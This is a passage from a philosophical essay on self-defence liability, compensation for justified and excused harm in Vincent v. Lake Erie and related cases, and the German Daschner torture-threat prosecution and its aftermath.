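A person can have a complaint about being stopped even when stopping him is permissible. He is liable to defensive force if using necessary and proportionate force to stop the threat he poses would not wrong him. Unlike desert, liability depends on there being a threat to stop. Once a robber has dropped his gun and surrendered, he may deserve punishment, but his victim may no longer shoot him.

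Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in her 1991 article "Self-Defense" that a person has no right that you not kill him if he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even if he is not at fault. This covers the man in the elevator, but it also covers a man whom the wind blows off a cliff towards you. Critics have replied that a falling body no more violates rights than a falling rock does. Michael Otsuka went further than these critics in a 1994 article that Finkelstein cites as an exception to the general consensus. He argued that if we may not kill innocent bystanders to save ourselves, we may not kill innocent threats or insane attackers either.

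In his influential book *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm, which a person can bear without being to blame. In his best-known example, a driver maintains her car and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone, while the pedestrian did nothing comparable.

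The psychotic attacker bears no responsibility, so on McMahan's theory he is not liable. Killing him wrongs him unless something else justifies it, and killing one person to save one other is hard to justify as the lesser evil. McMahan has been willing to accept that it is therefore doubtful whether the woman in the elevator may kill him. Most people will think this counts against the theory.

Jonathan Quong argues instead that a person becomes liable by treating others as if they lacked rights they in fact have. The woman who kills the harmless man with the samurai sword is liable, however reasonable her mistake, because what she does would be permissible only if he had lost his right not to be killed. The careful driver is not liable, because driving carefully is permissible even though pedestrians have all their rights.

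Quong adds that people may sometimes kill a threatening person who isn't liable, because they may give special weight to their own lives. That reasoning would permit the woman in the elevator to defend herself, but it's harder to see how it would permit a stranger to kill the attacker for her, which the law allows. Fletcher's appeal to autonomy explains the stranger's permission better.

In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Helen Frowe makes liability depend on whether a person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid posing an unjust threat and intentionally failed to take it. The man in the elevator had no such opportunity. Erdemović could avoid shooting prisoners, but only by accepting a serious risk of death. If that was not a reasonable opportunity, then on this account he was not liable to force from the people he was about to shoot, which is very hard to believe. A better view is that a person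 can reasonably be required to make even a very great sacrifice to avoid killing innocent people, though a court may still excuse someone who fails to make it.

Neither McMahan's account nor Quong's easily makes the pilot liable. McMahan holds that a justification removes liability. On Quong's account, the raid is permissible because of the lives it saves, and the pilot need not assume that the villagers lack rights. Steinhoff, by contrast, thinks that infringing someone's rights can be enough for liability even when the infringement is justified. Without Steinhoff's view, the villagers' justification for resisting has to rest on the special weight of their own lives.

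### How an excuse limits the force

Fletcher's original article favoured the German and Soviet approach, which gave a defender the same rights against sane and insane attackers. Blustein (1978), in *Proportionality and the Problem of the Psychotic Aggressor*, objected that this ignores the distinction the law draws between sane and insane people when it punishes them. Blustein argued that if it is wrong to punish a man for what his illness made him do, a potential victim should also be more tolerant of him than of a sane attacker, where possible.

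McMahan's theory gives this idea a firmer basis. If responsibility makes a person liable, less responsibility should make him liable to less harm. Suppose a woman can stop an attacker either by killing him or by slamming a heavy door, which will break her wrist. If he is a hired killer, she has a strong claim not to bear that injury for his sake. If he reasonably but mistakenly thinks she is about to kill him, she should probably accept the broken wrist. She may still resist him, but his excuse increases the harm she must bear to spare him.

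The same reasoning can affect whom a defender should harm. Suppose a prisoner at the farm near Pilica could have saved himself by killing either Erdemović, who was shooting under threat, or Gojković, the commander threatening him. Both were responsible for the danger, but Erdemović had a much stronger excuse, so the prisoner should have chosen Gojković.

Defenders rarely know enough to make these distinctions, and a woman with a knife at her throat can't be expected to diagnose the man holding it. Blustein therefore makes her duties depend on whether a reasonable person would think the attacker sane. The Soviet writer Slutskij, whom Fletcher cited in 1973, proposed that a defender who knew the attacker was insane should have to satisfy the law of necessity, while one who did not know could rely on ordinary self-defence. Other Soviet writers mostly rejected the proposal, but Slutskij was right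 that a defender's knowledge can affect what she should do.

### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

Even a culpable wrongdoer keeps some protection. Force against him must be necessary, so it is ruled out if a less harmful course would stop the threat. If the Ploofs had tied up in calm weather just to avoid anchoring, the caretaker could have untied their boat, but he could not have shot them instead. Powers cites a case in which an eight-year-old boy climbed onto a moving truck and fell off when the driver struck his hand with a whip. The boy had no right to be there, but the court held that the driver's employer could be liable for the injury if the driver had been trying to remove the boy.

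Necessity is more complicated when a victim could avoid violence by giving in. A man told "your money or your life" can usually save himself by handing over his wallet. Blustein thinks the man has no duty to comply with a demand the robber has no right to make, unless refusing would sacrifice something of greater moral value than what he is protecting. If victims had a general duty to comply, anyone willing to threaten violence could decide what other people must give up.

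Even necessary force must be proportionate. In Blustein's example, the only way to avoid a box on the ears is to push the assailant over a cliff. The push may be necessary, but it is plainly excessive. A proportionate response can still do more harm than it prevents. For example, most legal systems let a woman kill to prevent a rape. In *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor: Another View*, a reply to Fletcher, Mordechai Kremnitzer describes proportionality as a limit on the harm society will accept to protect a legitimate interest, not as a requirement that the harms be equal.

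Fletcher had argued in 1973 for dropping the limit. He reasoned that if the defender's autonomy is what matters, she should not have to surrender any of it to a wrongdoer. At its extreme, this would allow an owner to shoot a thief escaping with something trivial if there was no other way to stop him. German law long leaned in that direction, though some disagreed. In 1949 a Stuttgart court called the acquittal of a guard who had intentionally killed a fleeing petty thief "a gross violation of natural law". German writers later used a doctrine against abusing one's rights to rule out the worst cases. It seems simpler to accept that a thief does not lose his right to life by taking an apple.

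The threat must also be imminent. Fletcher thinks this requirement separates self-defence from revenge for past attacks and from pre-emptive attacks on people who might become dangerous. Blustein compares it with the line between preparing a crime and attempting it. Someone who has bought a gun may still change his mind, so it is too early to use force against him. Blustein admits the comparison works less well for a psychotic attacker, who may not be free to turn back.

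Robinson argues that imminence matters only as evidence of necessity. He imagines a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his captive in a week and brings the captive food every morning. If the captive's only chance of escape is to kill the kidnapper during one of these visits, it would be absurd to make him wait until the last day. This is convincing, and it helps explain why so many people thought the North Carolina court had treated Judy Norman unjustly.

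Imminence has a further purpose when people use force or break the law to prevent a danger to the public. Fletcher's example is someone who blows up the Alaska pipeline because he thinks it threatens the environment. He may be right about the harm, but the legislature has decided to allow the pipeline, and there is still time to challenge that decision lawfully. Protesters who obstruct an AI company to prevent a future catastrophe face the same objection. The objection doesn't apply to the kidnapper's captive, because he cannot call the police or go to court.

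## Vincent v. Lake Erie: who pays for justified and for excused harm

Ploof had a right to tie up at Putnam's dock, but the Vermont court did not have to decide who would have paid if his sloop had damaged the dock. A court in Minnesota faced that question in 1910. On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, on Lake Superior, when a storm began. By ten that night, when the crew had finished unloading, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and was still rising. The captain signalled for a tug, but none could come out, and shipping in the harbour practically stopped until the morning of the 29th.

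The ship would have drifted away if the crew had cast off her lines. They kept her tied up and replaced any line that broke or chafed, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept lifting her and throwing her against the dock. R. C. Vincent and the dock's other owners sued the shipping company for $1,200, alleging negligence, and a jury put the damage at $500 (Supreme Court of Minnesota, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co*, 1910).

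The court rejected the accusation. The storm was worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and the crew had shown "good judgment and prudent seamanship". The company thought it therefore owed nothing, but the court made it pay the $500 because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the Reynolds had come into the harbour disabled and the storm had thrown her against the dock, the company would have owed nothing. Justice O'Brien compared what the crew did to taking a valuable cable lying on the dock. However good their reason for taking it, nobody would deny that its owner could recover its value.

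Justice Lewis dissented, joined by Justice Jaggard. Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident, because the ship was lawfully at the dock when the storm broke and could not safely leave. He read the majority as admitting that the company would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and he saw no reason why replacing them should make the company liable. He also argued that a man who builds a dock and contracts with ships to moor there takes the risk of storms.

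The argument about the ropes is weaker than it looks, because the majority never said that the company would have escaped liability if the first ropes had held, and the crew chose to keep those ropes tied too. Lewis's argument about the contract is better, because someone who charges ships for using a dock can include storm damage in the price. Putnam could not do this, since he had never agreed to take in the Ploofs. But neither opinion mentions any agreement about storm damage, so it is hard to say that Vincent had accepted the risk of it.

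### Permission at a price

In 1926 the American legal scholar Francis Bohlen used the term "incomplete privilege" for cases like this. A privilege is a legal permission to do something that would otherwise be a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue. Self-defence is a complete privilege, because a woman who uses reasonable force against a robber owes him nothing for his injuries. Under an incomplete privilege, a person may use someone else's property in an emergency but must pay for the damage.

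The permission still matters even though the user has to pay, because without it Vincent could have cut the ropes. The American Law Institute recognised this permission in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law, partly so that owners could not use force to keep people out in an emergency.

Simons (1996) argues in *Justification in Private Law* that the company had to pay even though it did nothing wrong, because it did not cause the damage unjustly, but leaving Vincent to bear it would have been unjust. On this view, the company's payment puts everything right, whereas a careless captain who pays for the damage still ought to have been more careful.

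Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, an owner may not stop someone from damaging his property to avert a present danger if the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the damage, but he may claim compensation. De la Durantaye's *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden* (2014) explains that this claim is an exception in German private law, which usually makes people pay only if they have done something wrong. The code doesn't specify who must pay when one person damages property to save another. Courts and scholars have argued about this for a century, and two American restatements give different answers.

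The rule changes if the property itself is the source of the danger. Section 228 of LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* permits a person to destroy a threatening object if that is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. Someone who sinks a drifting barge before it wrecks his boathouse normally owes nothing, unless he was responsible for the danger. The Minnesota court made the same distinction when it noted that Vincent's property had not threatened the ship.

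### The hiker in the cabin

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known moral example in 1978. A blizzard strands a backpacker in the mountains. He breaks into an empty cabin, stays three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker did nothing wrong and that almost everyone would agree he owes the owner compensation.

He explained this with the distinction between infringing and violating a right, which Judith Jarvis Thomson drew in a 1976 lecture. The hiker infringes the owner's right to the cabin but does not violate it, because he is justified. The right still exists, so the owner has a claim to be paid. Feinberg and the legal philosopher Jules Coleman add that if the hiker then refuses to pay, he does violate the owner's rights.

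The explanation works less well if the debt is supposed to prove that the hiker infringed a right. The Minnesota court gave what amounts to a counterexample when it cited *Depue v. Flatau*, in which a farmer turned a sick cattle buyer out into a cold night and other people found him nearly frozen by the road the next morning. If the farmer had taken him in and paid for a doctor, the court suggested, the buyer would have owed the farmer the cost. But the buyer would not have infringed any right of the farmer's. People can owe money for benefits they received without infringing anyone's rights, so Feinberg needs another reason to say the cabin owner's right survives.

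Gardner's point about the broken car window, that an outweighed interest still counts, offers one. He calls this the "remainders thesis" and takes it from Kenneth Campbell, whose example is a person who kills a terrorist about to set off a bomb that would kill dozens. The killing is permissible but still regrettable, because the terrorist's life had value. Similarly, the hiker's need outweighs the reason not to burn someone's furniture but does not remove that reason. Scott Hershovitz relies on Gardner when he says it is a mistake to think a justified wrong is no wrong at all. He uses "wrong" to include permissible breaches of duty.

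But regretting a harm doesn't by itself create a duty to compensate for it. The person who killed the terrorist may regret it deeply, but nobody thinks he should compensate the terrorist's family. In his later work on tort law, Gardner explained how such a duty arises. If I fail to do what I had reason to do, that reason is still a reason to do the next best thing. The hiker could not leave the owner's furniture alone, so he should come as close to that as he still can, usually by replacing it.

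This is persuasive for the cabin but doesn't adequately explain the case of the terrorist, whose life also gave people a reason not to kill him. The difference is probably that he lost his claim by making himself liable to defensive force, while the cabin owner had done nothing to lose his. A debt therefore seems to require both an outweighed reason and a victim who still has a right. If so, the remainder helps explain what the hiker should do about the owner's right but cannot replace that right.

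### Damage that saves a life

Christie (2006) makes the opposing case in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, pointing out that the storm threatened only property. The crew were safe enough to change the ropes, and one witness said that at worst the ship would have gone aground on soft mud. Feinberg and Coleman nevertheless treat the decision as a guide to what people owe after damaging property to save a life.

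Christie thinks people who damage another's property to escape danger owe nothing, provided that nobody involved was at fault for the danger. In *Mouse's Case*, the judges said that if a storm alone had endangered the ferry, each passenger had to bear his own loss. In the 1950s the House of Lords held that a tanker's owners did not have to pay to clean up oil the crew had discharged to keep the ship from breaking up. The Restatement's rule does require payment, but its drafters admitted that there was "scarcely any authority" for part of it. Christie found only one decision that clearly applied the rule to someone escaping danger, a Texas case about a driver who swerved off the road and did $270 of damage. That court had relied on the Restatement.

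*Mouse's Case* is easier to reconcile with Feinberg than Christie allows. The man who lost his casket was on the ferry, so throwing it overboard helped to save him too, whereas the cabin owner was not in danger from the blizzard. The tanker case is harder to explain this way, because the people whose shore was covered in oil gained nothing from the rescue.

Christie also worries that a pilot making a forced landing might choose rocky ground over an expensive flower garden if somebody had to pay for the flowers. This is not very convincing, because the airline or its insurer would normally pay, and a pilot who is about to crash has better reasons to choose the safer ground. The worry about incentives is more serious when a stranger breaks down a door to save someone else and then receives the bill. A good solution would be to charge the person rescued instead of the rescuer, an option the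 German code leaves open.

Christie is more flexible on the moral question. He accepts that someone who damages property to save a life has some obligation to the owner, but doubts that it is always an obligation to pay for all the damage. A poor hiker need not give his last coin to a millionaire, who might find the offer insulting. He may owe only thanks and a willingness to let others use his own property in an emergency. This seems right about what a decent owner would demand, but it doesn't show that the owner has no claim, since people can also choose not to collect an ordinary debt.

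Christie's most unusual conclusion is that no one has a general privilege to destroy another person's property to save their own, or to use it over the owner's objections. On that view, if the cabin's owner had been there, he could have refused to give a starving hiker his food. Few people would accept this. But Christie's view is more plausible when only property is at stake. He asks why private individuals should have a power to take other people's belongings that normally only governments have.

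### The cost of staying at the dock

The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib explains *Vincent* as a case of unjust enrichment, in which the company had to pay because it would otherwise have kept a benefit at Vincent's expense. Simons thinks the company had to pay because Vincent had suffered a loss. The amount the company owes can differ between the two explanations.

Suppose the Reynolds was worth $100,000 and had a one-in-five chance of being lost if the crew cast off. Staying at the dock then avoided an expected loss of $20,000 and did $500 of damage. Suppose also that two nights at the dock normally cost $200. All these figures except the $500 are invented.

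If the company pays nothing, it keeps the whole benefit while Vincent bears the whole cost of its safety. If it pays him $500, he has lost nothing, and it is still $19,500 better off than if the crew had cast off. The permission to stay prevents Vincent from exploiting the storm. If he had been allowed to refuse, he could have demanded almost $20,000 to let the ship stay.

A rule that made the company hand over its gain would fit the facts badly. It would give Vincent up to $20,000 for a damaged dock, but nothing if the ship had sunk despite the crew's efforts. Weinrib replies that the company's gain was the use of the dock, not the survival of a ship it already owned. But then the company should have paid only the usual charge of $200, leaving Vincent to pay the other $300 for repairs. The court awarded the cost of the damage, so Simons explains the amount better. The benefit still helps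 to explain why the company should bear that cost, since the company chose to exchange damage to the dock for the safety of the ship.

The calculation also limits the permission. If the storm had threatened only a rowing boat worth $300, its owner would not have been justified in doing $500 of damage to save it. He would still have owed the $500, but Vincent would have been entitled to cast the boat off.

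### Permissible risks

The crew of the Reynolds knew they were damaging the dock, but many permissible acts only risk harm. Some of these also require compensation if the harm occurs. Simons imagines Holly, who keeps a wild boar in her yard. She takes extraordinary precautions, and the risk is too small for a court to make her give up the boar, but it escapes and mauls a neighbour. Traditional tort law makes her compensate the neighbour, whereas a motorist who drives carefully and still causes an accident usually owes nothing.

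Fletcher proposed an explanation in 1972. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, so each accepts the others' risks in return for being allowed to drive. Holly's neighbours don't keep boars, so she exposes them to a danger that they don't impose on her, and fairness requires her to pay when it causes harm. Fletcher's principle is controversial, and Simons does not commit himself to its details. It doesn't fit pedestrians well, because they face far more danger from drivers than they create. Even so, it shows how a person can be entitled to impose a risk and still have to pay for the harm it causes.

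The neighbours might want payment for the danger before the boar has hurt anyone. Weinrib thinks they have no claim, because a possible injury is not yet an injury. Simons thinks justice could support damages for people who were endangered but not harmed. The law is usually closer to Weinrib's view, so someone can expose others to danger for years without owing them compensation.

### Excused people pay too

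A defendant with an excuse may have to pay too. In *Gilbert v. Stone*, an English case of 1648, twelve armed men had threatened to kill the defendant unless he entered the plaintiff's land and took his horse, and the court held that duress was no defence to the claim. One could argue that the defendant was justified rather than excused, since a life matters more than a horse, but he would have had to pay on either view.

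*McGuire v. Almy* is a harder test, because the defendant was insane and so had what Gardner would call an exemption, not just an excuse. Florence McGuire had been Dorothy Almy's nurse for about fourteen months. On 19 April 1932 she heard Almy smashing furniture in her locked room. Almy threatened to kill anyone who came in, but McGuire was afraid Almy would hurt herself on the broken pieces. When McGuire went in and tried to take hold of Almy's hand, Almy hit her on the head with a furniture leg.

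In *McGuire v. Almy* (1937), the jury awarded McGuire $1,500, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict. The court held that an insane person who intentionally injures someone must pay whenever a sane person would have to. The insane person must have been able to form the intention and must actually have formed it, but it doesn't matter that a delusion caused it. The court left open whether the same rule should apply to carelessness. It also held that McGuire had not consented to the danger, because she was trying to do her job in an emergency that Almy had created.

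The court collected several reasons from earlier cases. Liability encourages relatives to supervise an insane person more carefully. It also spares civil courts the difficult inquiries into mental capacity that criminal courts must make. Insane people pay for their own keep if they can, so they should also pay for the damage they do, and a rich one should not live in comfort while her victim bears the cost. The last reason has some appeal, but it would apply just as well to a rich stranger, so it doesn't explain why Almy in particular owed McGuire anything. The judges acknowledged that eminent writers considered the rule a relic of a time when people paid for harm regardless of fault.

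*Inexcusable Wrongs* (Goldberg, 2015) offers a better explanation. It argues that tort law can reasonably refuse excuses because it lets victims hold people answerable for the injuries they wrongfully inflict. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Goldberg gave the example of a driver who is determined to be careful and usually is, but makes one mistake and injures someone. The driver still has to pay, despite having good intentions. Goldberg calls such torts "inexcusable" because the law holds people liable for them even when, in his words, they have "a pretty good explanation" for what they did.

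This explains the contrast with criminal law. The state can decline to punish Almy without making anyone else worse off, but in a civil case the loss has already happened, and excusing Almy leaves it with McGuire. Fletcher had argued that compulsion and unavoidable ignorance should excuse people in tort as well. Weinrib raised the same objection to this, that compassion for the defendant does not explain why the plaintiff should bear the loss.

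Simons thinks an explanation is sometimes available. He imagines a driver, Edward, who swerves left to avoid a child and hits a parked car, when swerving right would have harmed nothing. The law treats the emergency as a partial excuse and makes Edward pay only if he was rash or reckless. Simons suggests victims may be entitled to expect only as much care as they would manage in the same position. The car's owner would probably have done no better in a split second, so he cannot complain about Edward. A dock owner who deliberately used someone else's property to save his own would expect to pay, which may be why an emergency can spare Edward from paying but not the shipping company.

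Courts have also been inconsistent about reasonable mistakes. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), an Illinois court made hunters pay for a dog that they had honestly mistaken for a wolf. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), a Colorado jeweller had shot a police officer whom he mistook for a rioter, and the court held that a reasonable belief in the need for self-defence would defeat the officer's claim. The second rule is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's reasoning, because the officer was as innocent as the dog's owner and suffered far worse harm. German law also departs from *McGuire*. It generally relieves people of liability if they were too mentally disturbed to decide freely, but a court may still order them to pay if fairness requires it. Goldberg shows that a policy of refusing excuses is coherent, but a gentler policy can be coherent too.

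### What still depends on the plea

People who cause harm therefore often owe compensation even when they are justified or excused, but the reason differs between the two cases. The company owed Vincent money because it had permissibly used his dock to protect its ship. Almy gained nothing by hitting McGuire, so her debt rests instead on having injured someone who had a right not to be injured.

Suppose the ship had done the same $500 of damage to the dock, but the captain had stayed because a false but credible warning persuaded him that a storm made it unsafe to leave, when he could have left easily. He would have had an excuse but no justification. In a third version, he causes the same damage by holding the ship against the dock out of spite.

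| | Real storm | False warning | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea | Justification | Excuse | None |
| Compensation | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Ground of the debt | Permissible use of the dock | Blameless wrong | Culpable wrong |
| Could Vincent refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What else does the captain owe? | Thanks and an explanation | An apology | An apology that admits fault |
| Punitive damages? | No | No | Possibly |

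In the real storm, an apology would be slightly out of place. The captain could say he was sorry about the dock, but he would do the same again, and Vincent should want him to. After the false warning, he should admit that he had no right to be there, though nobody can blame him for thinking he did. Almy's position is harder, because a person may be unable to apologise sincerely for something she did while insane. She could still acknowledge later that McGuire had not deserved it.

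American courts award punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's loss, for malicious or reckless conduct. A justification or a complete excuse rules them out, while a partial excuse might only reduce them. Weinrib would reject them even for the spiteful captain, because compensation already covers the victim's loss and anything more is punishment.

The power to refuse matters most before the harm happens. Vincent could have untied the ship of the captain who believed the false warning, if he knew that it could leave safely, but he had to let the ship stay in the real storm. That was fair partly because he received the money to repair his dock after losing control of it for two nights. The argument is much weaker if the person using the property cannot pay. A penniless hiker may still enter the cabin, because his life is worth more than the furniture, but a company that wants to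 protect its profits by endangering other people's property should be able to cover the damage. The company cannot use *Vincent* at all to justify risking catastrophes too large to compensate.

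## The Daschner case: condemning an act without fully blaming the agent

Compensation does not show whether anyone did wrong, because the shipping company had to pay Vincent even though its crew had acted permissibly. People usually expect a criminal court to settle that question. In December 2004 a court in Frankfurt judged a senior police officer who, hoping to save a child, had ordered a subordinate to threaten a prisoner with pain.

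The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler, a banker's son, to his flat and suffocated him. He hid the body under a jetty about an hour's drive away and demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. After he collected the ransom, police watched him, and they arrested him on 30 September. Under questioning, he said that two other men were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

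Wolfgang Daschner, Frankfurt's deputy police chief, feared that the boy was dying of hunger and cold. That evening and again the next morning, he ordered his officers to question Gäfgen while inflicting pain. His heads of department refused and suggested more questioning and a meeting between Gäfgen and the boy's family. Daschner then gave the order to a detective named Ennigkeit, who told Gäfgen that a specially trained officer was coming to cause him considerable pain. A police doctor had agreed to supervise. After about ten minutes Gäfgen said where the body was, so nobody carried out the threat. He later alleged that Ennigkeit had also hit him, but the courts did not find this proved.

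Daschner recorded the order in the police file the same day and wrote that his only aim had been to save the boy's life. The Frankfurt court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting a subordinate to commit it. Gäfgen was already serving a life sentence for murder.

### Whether the threat was justified

The court rejected necessity because the threat violated human dignity, which the German constitution makes inviolable. It held that nobody may weigh dignity against other interests, even a child's life. It also rejected a plea under section 32 of the Criminal Code, which permits necessary force to defend someone else against an unlawful attack.

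Braum (2005) supports the verdict in *Erosionen der Menschenwürde* and explains that the plea failed for two reasons. The threat was unnecessary, because the investigators had not yet tried the meeting with the boy's family. Even if necessary, it would have been an unacceptable means of defence, because it violated Gäfgen's dignity. If the court had relied only on the lack of necessity, police who had tried everything else might have been justified in making the same threat.

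Some German scholars think police should be allowed to torture a suspect to save an innocent person's life. Ambos (2008) sets out their arguments in *May a State Torture Suspects to Save the Life of Innocents?* but rejects their conclusion. They argue that a kidnapped child has dignity too, and that the kidnapper can avoid the pain by telling the truth, while the child can only wait for rescue. They also find it odd that police may shoot a hostage-taker dead to save a hostage but may not threaten to hurt a kidnapper to save a child.

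Braum replies that a marksman can see whom he has to stop and does not need that person's help, while an interrogator is trying to force out information that the suspect may not have. This is a good reply to Daschner, since the police did not know whether Gäfgen had acted alone, and a false answer could have wasted hours. It works less well against an imagined case where the police are certain that the suspect knows where the child is. In that case, the prohibition has to rest on dignity itself, or on the danger that officers would abuse any permission to torture.

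Ambos also points out that if the threat had been lawful, Gäfgen would have had no right to defend himself against it. Few people will feel sorry for him, but if the permission depended on good evidence, the police could also lawfully threaten an innocent suspect whom they reasonably took for the kidnapper. It is much harder to say that an innocent person would have no right to resist.

Even someone who would allow torture to save a child has difficulty justifying what Daschner did, because Jakob was already dead. On Robinson's, Fletcher's and Gardner's theories, his mistake could at most excuse him.

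### Whether Daschner had an excuse

Section 35 could not excuse Daschner, because Jakob was neither his relative nor someone close to him. Braum reports that the court also rejected an unwritten excuse of necessity and a plea of mistake.

The court's findings make an excuse hard to defend. Daschner first gave the order the evening before Ennigkeit carried it out, so he had a night to reconsider. His heads of department, who were working on the same case, refused and offered him alternatives. He could hardly claim to have thought the threat was lawful, since the court found that he had knowingly defied clear prohibitions.

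Ambos would allow an excuse in a more extreme case. He thinks that torture is always wrong, but that a court may excuse an investigator who had no other way to obtain information that would save lives. The state's prohibition would remain absolute, but the court would recognise the conflict the investigator faced.

### Three possible messages

Besides deciding what should happen to Daschner, the court was telling the public, including other police officers, what to think of his order. It could have sent any of three messages.

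| Message | Decision | What another officer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The threat was permissible | Acquittal | Officers may make such threats |
| The threat was wrong, but Daschner is not to blame | Acquittal | Officers must not make such threats, though a court may excuse one who does |
| The threat was wrong, and Daschner is partly to blame | Conviction and a reduced sentence | Officers must not make such threats, and one who does will deserve some blame |

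The court chose the third. It set Daschner's fine at 90 daily payments of €120 (€10,800) and Ennigkeit's at 60 daily payments of €60 (€3,600). In German law the number of payments mainly reflects guilt and the size of each reflects income, so the court treated Daschner as more culpable. But it suspended both fines, so neither man would have to pay unless he committed another offence during a probation period. According to *Germany* (2005), a report on the socialist news site WSWS, the usual sentence for aggravated coercion is six months to five years in prison.

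Some of the court's reasons for leniency amount to a partial excuse. The two men were exhausted, under extreme pressure and wanted only to save the boy. Other reasons, such as the long proceedings, the media attention and the damage to their careers, had no bearing on how culpable they were for the threat. The court also weighed two factors against Daschner: he had not acted on impulse, and the threat could have endangered Gäfgen's murder conviction.

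The judges thought the convictions had already made it clear that officials may not use force to obtain information, so they saw no need to collect the fines. They used the convictions to condemn the act and the sentences to show how little they blamed the men.

That was a sensible division, but the public could easily misunderstand it as either a condemnation or a reprieve. WSWS reported that the presiding judge had stressed that Daschner would escape a criminal conviction, whereas the European court described him as convicted. The confusion comes from section 59, an unusual provision under which a court finds the defendant guilty but only cautions him and holds the penalty in reserve.

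### The European court's objection

In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not severe enough to count as torture. It accepted that the officers had been trying to save a child, but held that the prohibition has no exceptions, whatever the motive. The Court found that the German courts had acknowledged the wrong clearly enough but had responded inadequately, because suspended, "almost token fines" would not deter other officers. Daschner had also become head of the police authority for technology, logistics and administration, and the judges doubted that Germany had taken the matter seriously.

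In a partly dissenting opinion published by the European Court of Human Rights, Judge Casadevall argued that the majority was only confirming what German courts had already said. He was right about the wording of the German judgments, but people also judge how serious a condemnation is by what follows it. Joel Feinberg argued in a 1965 essay that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses disapproval. A fine that the offender will probably never pay expresses little disapproval. An officer who expected to break the law only once could have worked out that he would never have to pay the fine.

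The European court also said that it was not its job to assess how guilty each officer was. It therefore argued for a heavier sentence to deter others and protect prisoners' rights, not because it had found that Daschner deserved more blame. This is a weakness in its argument, because it is unfair to punish someone more than he deserves to deter his colleagues. If Daschner had had a complete excuse, any fine would have been unfair, however useful.

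But he was partly to blame, and a fine of €10,800 does not seem too much for a man who overrode the objections of all the department heads on the case. The Frankfurt court could have made him pay it and still shown that it sympathised with his motive. The objection to his promotion is stronger, because refusing to make him head of a police authority would not have exaggerated his guilt.

### Damages for the kidnapper

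Gäfgen also sued the state of Hesse, which employed the officers. In 2007 an appeal court refused him legal aid, partly because it thought the officers' convictions and the exclusion of his forced statements from his trial had given him enough satisfaction. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that decision in *1 BvR 1807/07*. It said that whether these measures were enough was a difficult question that no court of final instance had yet settled.

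In 2011 a Frankfurt court awarded Gäfgen €3,000. According to Shine's news report *Killer gets damages over threat by police*, the award was for the threat itself. The court rejected his claim that the questioning had caused him mental trauma and ordered him to pay most of the costs. Connor, reporting for Deutsche Welle, quotes a police union that found the result "emotionally difficult to endure".

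The union's reaction is understandable, but the award did not lessen Gäfgen's guilt for murder or add to Daschner's for coercion. By making it, the court recognised that a murderer keeps some rights in custody and that the state had infringed one of them. Because the state was liable, the court could uphold that right without increasing Daschner's punishment. The courts condemned the threat in their reasons, where they called it a violation of human dignity, and not through the payment itself.

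### Answering for the act

The philosopher Antony Duff explains why a conviction condemns even if no punishment follows. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he describes a criminal trial as a way for a political community to call one of its members to answer for a public wrong. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant committed the offence, which gives the defendant something to answer for. He can then offer a justification or an excuse. If he has no adequate answer, the court convicts him, and so tells him and everyone else that he deserves condemnation.

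On this view, a person with an excuse owed the community an answer and gave a good one, unlike someone whom the police should never have charged. The community cannot properly ask for an answer from a person with an exemption, such as a small child.

One objection is that people who did the right thing should not have to answer to anybody. The woman who smashed a car window to save a child might resent having to explain herself in court. Duff can reply that there is a general reason not to smash other people's windows, so the owner may fairly ask her why she did it. That doesn't mean a prosecutor should charge her when the explanation is obvious.

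Daschner began to answer for his order before anyone charged him, by writing his note for the file. The Frankfurt court counted this in his favour, and it sets him apart from officers who beat prisoners and hide it. But the note defended the order as justified, and the court rejected that justification. His later promotion is troubling on Duff's account because Hesse called him to answer in court, found his answer inadequate and then put him in charge of a police authority.

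### Verdicts that give the reason

Daschner's judges could explain their decision in writing, but an American jury usually announces only "guilty" or "not guilty". If a jury had acquitted him, nobody could have told whether it thought the threat was right or merely felt sorry for him.

Robinson holds that criminal law must set out in advance what people may not do, and determine afterwards whether someone who did it is blameworthy enough to be liable. A plain acquittal can mislead the public into thinking that excused conduct is allowed. He has therefore proposed separate verdicts, one declaring that the defendant's conduct was permissible and another declaring that it was wrong but that the defendant is blameless.

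Robinson's separate verdicts would help most when everyone agrees about the facts, as they largely did about Daschner's order, but they are much less practical when the facts are in dispute. Suppose a man claims he killed in self-defence. Seven jurors think the dead man really was attacking him, and five think the defendant made a reasonable mistake. All twelve want to acquit, but neither of Robinson's verdicts has unanimous support. The judge could let them return a plain acquittal, but once the other verdicts exist, people may assume that a defendant who gets a plain one had something to hide.

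The standard of proof causes another difficulty. As Chin argued against reading messages into acquittals, a jury with a reasonable doubt has not found that the killing was justified. A verdict of blameless wrongdoing could be worse, because it publicly attributes a wrong to an acquitted defendant who may have no way to appeal. A legislature would also have to decide how to classify mistaken defenders, whom Robinson would excuse and the usual American rule would justify, before jurors could choose the right verdict.

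These are good reasons not to require such verdicts from every jury, but they hardly apply to a public inquiry into an AI company, which can make detailed findings without convicting anyone.

### Rules for the public and rules for judges

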